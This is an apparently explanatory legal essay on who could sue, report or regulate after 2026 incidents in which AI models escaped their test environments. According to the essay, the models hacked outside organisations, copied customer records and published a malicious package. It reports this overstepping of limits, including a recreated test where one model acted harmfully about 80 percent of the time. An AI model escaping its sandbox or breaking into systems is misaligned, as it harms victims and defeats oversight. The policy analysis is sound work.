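The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act also lets hacking victims sue, usually if they lost at least $5,000 within a year. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, argue that a company could be reckless under the Act if it disables a model's safeguards and leaves the test environment connected to outside networks. This theory fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, because OpenAI knew its test had one outside connection, while Anthropic thought its own had none. However, recklessness alone is not enough, because the provision they rely on requires *intentional* access that recklessly causes damage.

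Their best precedent is the 1991 appeal of a student whose self-copying program spread out of control. The court upheld his conviction although he had not meant to cause damage. He had, however, released the program on purpose. The Act also bars civil suits over negligently designed software. As of August, according to Cohen and colleagues, no court had decided how to judge intent when an AI system breaks into a computer.

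Contract law might offer a simpler claim. In a separate British case, a Claude model misbehaved on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler suggests that breach of the platform's terms may be the most immediate claim. The registry that hosted the malicious package could try the same argument. Most American states accept that a program can make a contract for its owner without any human knowing, though Anthropic could reply that it never authorised the model to open an account. The registry's systems removed the package after about an hour, so the registry's losses were probably small.

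To sue in an American federal court, people whose records a model copied would need to show concrete harm. In the EU, they could claim for distress under the GDPR. The EU's new product liability rules compensate only individuals, so they would not help the hacked companies.

### Which reports were due

The victims had the clearest reporting duties. If one of the organisations was in the EU and learned from Anthropic on 27 July that a model had copied its customers' data, it would have had 72 hours to tell its data protection authority, unless the breach was unlikely to put anyone at risk. California also requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that AI developers have no comparable duty to tell the public that a model has escaped.

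Anthropic probably did not have to report the incidents under SB 53, California's frontier AI law. Nobody died or was injured, and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. On 10 August a state official told lawmakers that OpenAI's similar hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The newspaper concludes that SB 53 did not cover Anthropic's incidents either, but quotes no official on that point.

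Large developers must also send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*). Anthropic might have to mention the break-ins in that summary, but only if they were part of such an assessment.

The EU Code of Practice's five-day reporting deadline might have applied. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on 24 July, so a report would have been due by 29 July if the breaches were serious enough and the Code covers tests. Anthropic's July account mentions the victims and the software registry it contacted, but no regulator.

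These deadlines start only when a company discovers the incident. The January break-in went unnoticed until August. Casar, a Democratic congressman, complained to Anthropic that another had gone undetected for about three months, and that the company had not told him how often its models had left their test environments in the past year (Casar, 2026). He had no subpoena, so Anthropic did not have to answer. Reporting deadlines therefore need to come with a duty to investigate.

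### Which agencies could act

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported in October in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The FTC could accuse a company of deception if the company had told customers that its tests were sealed off when they were not. Unfairness would be harder to prove, because the agency would have to show substantial injury to consumers.

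California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is investigating OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face, and his office is monitoring the rest of the industry, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta as saying that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to prevent cyberattacks by their models during testing as well as after release. This is a prosecutor's opinion, and a judge might disagree that developers have this legal duty.

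The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Officially, the Commission has only asked the companies for information, including whether their models had hit any organisations in the EU, and is assessing the replies.

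| Possible action | The main legal doubt | What an authority has decided |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence suit by a hacked company | Whether financial loss alone is enough | No reported ruling |
| Computer fraud suit or prosecution | Whether anyone intended the access | No reported ruling |
| Report under SB 53 | Whether harm to computers is enough | OpenAI's hack fell below the threshold; nothing announced on Anthropic's |
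| FTC action | Whether the company deceived or injured consumers | Subpoenas, but no finding |
| Fine under the EU AI Act | Whether the Act covers tests before release | Requests for information, but no finding |

Some of the harm probably falls outside every regime. A business that spent an afternoon checking its computers has lost too little to make suing worthwhile. Programmers may trust public software registries a little less, but no one can recover damages for that. Irregular built all four test environments, but SB 53 and Article 55 of the AI Act impose duties on model developers, not on the companies that build their tests.

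The largest gap concerns the danger that the incidents revealed. When Anthropic recreated one of the tests, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. No victim can claim damages for a model's tendency to act harmfully. Gabriel Weil has proposed punitive damages for near misses, which would put a price on that risk, but no legislature has adopted his proposal.

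### When one law affects a case under another

An injured person can often use a company's breach of a safety statute to prove negligence. In many American states the breach is enough to establish negligence, provided the legislature meant the statute to prevent this kind of harm to this kind of person. In an English case from 1874, a shipowner had ignored a rule that animals on deck must be kept in pens, and the sea washed a customer's sheep overboard. The customer could not rely on the rule, because Parliament had made it to stop the spread of disease. A company that sued over a hack and relied on SB 53 would have a similar problem, since that law is about catastrophes.

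Obeying a safety rule can protect a defendant to very different degrees:

- **No defence.** Compliance is usually only evidence of care. A jury may still decide that a sensible company would have done more.
- **A partial defence.** A court presumes that a company which met a standard was careful, but the victim can prove otherwise. Ohio's draft law on AI certification would work this way.
- **A full defence.** Under an Ohio law of 2018, a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity standard can defeat a tort claim that its poor security led to a data breach.

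Federal approval can also block a state lawsuit altogether. In 2008 the US Supreme Court rejected the claim of a patient whose heart catheter had burst, because the Food and Drug Administration had approved the device before sale. A year later it upheld damages for inadequate warning to a musician who had lost her arm after a drug injection, although the same agency had approved the drug's label. Congress had expressly barred states from adding requirements for medical devices, but not for drugs. An AI developer in the United States has no such approval to rely on. In the EU, compliance protects a manufacturer from product liability only if a legal requirement itself caused the defect.

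Voluntary promises can become binding too. In 2026, OpenAI and other developers agreed to a White House framework that includes independent audits. Duball describes the framework as nonbinding, but if a company advertised such audits and then skipped them, the FTC could treat the advertisement as deceptive.

An agency's case can save private plaintiffs much of the work of proving their own. In 1979 the Supreme Court let shareholders rely on a judge's finding, in a case brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission, that their company had issued a misleading statement. The company could not argue the point again. A settlement without an admission, like RealPage's with the Justice Department, gives later plaintiffs no such finding, which is one reason companies settle.

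In EU competition law, national courts hearing damages claims must accept a Commission decision that a company broke the rules. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, so a company fined by the AI Office could still try to dispute the breach when a victim sued.

A company's own account can also become evidence, because American courts generally let plaintiffs use a defendant's statements against it. A jury might therefore see Anthropic's September assessment. But federal courts do not accept later safety improvements as proof of earlier carelessness, so a company can fix its tests without worrying that the fix will count against it. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to record their reasons before they switch off a safeguard. That record would help a company if it had checked the network connection, but hurt it if its staff had warned about the connection.

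### Can the federal government block state AI laws?

In the United States, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. A federal statute can have this effect even if it doesn't mention AI, but an executive order alone cannot. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law that required large platforms to block deceptive election deepfakes, because Section 230 protected the platforms.

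President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 therefore works indirectly. It told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. The order also asked for a proposal to Congress for a single national standard that would leave some state laws in place, including those on child safety.

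The task force can argue that a state AI law unconstitutionally burdens trade between states. That argument became harder to make in 2023, when the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the farms affected were in other states. The Justice Department has also backed xAI's challenge to Colorado's 2024 AI law, but the legislature replaced that law before any court ruled on it.

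Political pressure can block state AI regulation faster than a lawsuit. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, died in the state Senate after the administration sent a letter opposing it. Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator and will join the Senate.

Congress could impose a general freeze on state AI laws but has not done so. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze from a budget bill. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a three-year freeze on 4 June 2026 (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Their draft would also have made some existing federal AI programmes permanent (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).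 House Democrats rejected the draft within hours (Tech Times, *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years*, 2026).

In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would create new safety duties and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Revisions to the House proposals in November would instead let states keep stronger laws. Congress had passed none of these proposals by early December. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) thinks the Democrats' gains in the midterm elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

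The effect of a freeze depends on its wording. The June draft covered state laws on AI *development*, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026). The draft would probably have suspended California's and New York's frontier laws but not Colorado's new law on automated decisions, which regulates use. Congress would also have to say whether a freeze covers tort claims. In the catheter case, the Supreme Court treated the duty to pay damages as a state "requirement" that federal law could displace. A freeze without an exception for lawsuits might therefore block a hacked company's negligence claim against a developer.

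### One national rule or fifty experiments

The best argument for a national rule is that developers sell the same model in every state. If California requires a safety test, people in Texas get the tested model and perhaps a higher price, although they never voted for California's legislators. A model from a state with weak rules can also hack a hospital anywhere. And when a developer has to report the same incident to New York and California by different deadlines, the duplication brings little benefit to anyone.

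The cost of complying with different state laws is a weak reason for the June freeze in particular. The main duties in the frontier laws apply only to large developers, which can afford to file a second form. Small businesses have more trouble with differing state rules on hiring or lending software, but the freeze would probably have left those rules in place.

Supporters of state laws can point to the laws on data breaches. In 2002, California passed the first law requiring companies to disclose them. Every other state had followed by 2018, while Congress never passed a general law. The states found a useful rule, though companies now have to comply with 50 versions of it.

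Something similar has begun with frontier AI. New York copied California's definitions, and Illinois added the yearly audits that California lacks. The break-ins of 2026 showed a weakness in SB 53's reporting threshold, so other states can now write one that covers more incidents. If Congress enacted a three-year freeze in early 2027, those states would have to wait until 2030.

A federal minimum that states could exceed would keep most of the benefits of both approaches. Congress could add a common reporting form and a single deadline, since states learn little from varying those. The June draft's twice-yearly audits of the leading developers would have improved on SB 53, but Congress could require them without stopping states from passing their own rules.

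### Meta v. Bundeskartellamt

In the EU, the AI Act already prevents member states from adding most of their own AI rules on the same subjects. The more common problem there is that different authorities judge the same conduct under different laws, which the EU Court of Justice addressed in July 2023 in *Meta v. Bundeskartellamt* (C-252/21).

In 2019, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, ordered Facebook to stop combining users' data from Instagram, WhatsApp and outside websites without their consent. It argued that Facebook was abusing its dominant position by imposing terms that broke data protection law. The company replied that only data protection authorities could decide whether it had broken the GDPR.

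The Court held that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR if it needs to do so to establish an abuse. But it has to cooperate with the data protection authorities:

1. It must check whether a data protection authority or the Court has already ruled on the same or similar conduct. If so, it cannot contradict that ruling, though it can draw its own conclusions under competition law.
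2. If it is unsure about an earlier ruling, or if a data protection authority is already examining the conduct, it must consult that authority and, where appropriate, wait for its decision.
3. If the data protection authority does not object or reply within a reasonable time, it can continue.

A company that breaches the GDPR does not automatically break competition law. The competition authority must still prove dominance and abuse, and it cannot impose fines under the GDPR. But a company's market power also matters in data protection law, because people may not consent freely if they have no realistic alternative.

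The ruling could apply to a dominant platform that trains an AI model on its users' posts. Meta began doing this in Europe in 2025. A consumer group asked a Cologne court to stop it, but the court provisionally found no breach of the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act. A competition authority that wanted to treat such training as an abuse of dominance would first have to consult Ireland's data protection authority, which is Meta's lead supervisor and had let the plan go ahead.

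### One model and several EU supervisors

| Law | Who supervises | Highest fine, as a share of worldwide turnover |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission's AI Office | 3 percent |
| AI Act, most high-risk systems | National market surveillance authorities | 3 percent for breaking the main duties |
| GDPR | National data protection authorities, with one leading in cross-border cases | 4 percent |
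| DSA, very large platforms | Mainly the Commission | 6 percent |

The AI Office also supervises AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, so it can examine both a chatbot and the model behind it. If another company builds hiring software on the same model and sells it to a hospital, a national authority supervises the software.

Suppose one of the organisations Claude broke into was Dutch and held customers' records. The AI Office would ask whether Anthropic had assessed and reduced the risk of such an attack. The Dutch data protection authority would ask why the records were so easy to reach, since Anthropic says its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. It might also ask what Anthropic did with any copied data. The DSA would be relevant only if the organisation ran an online platform. The data protection authority could therefore fine the victim for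 poor security while lawyers were still arguing over whether the AI Act applied to the test.

Complying with the AI Act is no defence under the GDPR, because the Act expressly leaves data protection law intact. The Act is better coordinated with the DSA. According to the Act's preamble, a very large platform that builds a model into its service should be presumed to meet the Act's corresponding duties for that model if it meets the DSA's risk duties. This presumption ends if the model creates significant systemic risks that the DSA does not cover.

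Two authorities can sometimes fine a company for the same conduct. Belgium's postal regulator fined the postal company bpost €2.3 million over its discounts, and the competition authority later fined it €37.4 million over the same discounts. In 2022 the Court of Justice accepted that such double proceedings can be lawful if the two laws pursue different aims and clear rules make the overlap predictable. The authorities must also coordinate, act close together in time and keep the total penalty proportionate. If the AI Office and a data protection authority both wanted to fine Anthropic over the same break-in, they would therefore have to share evidence early.
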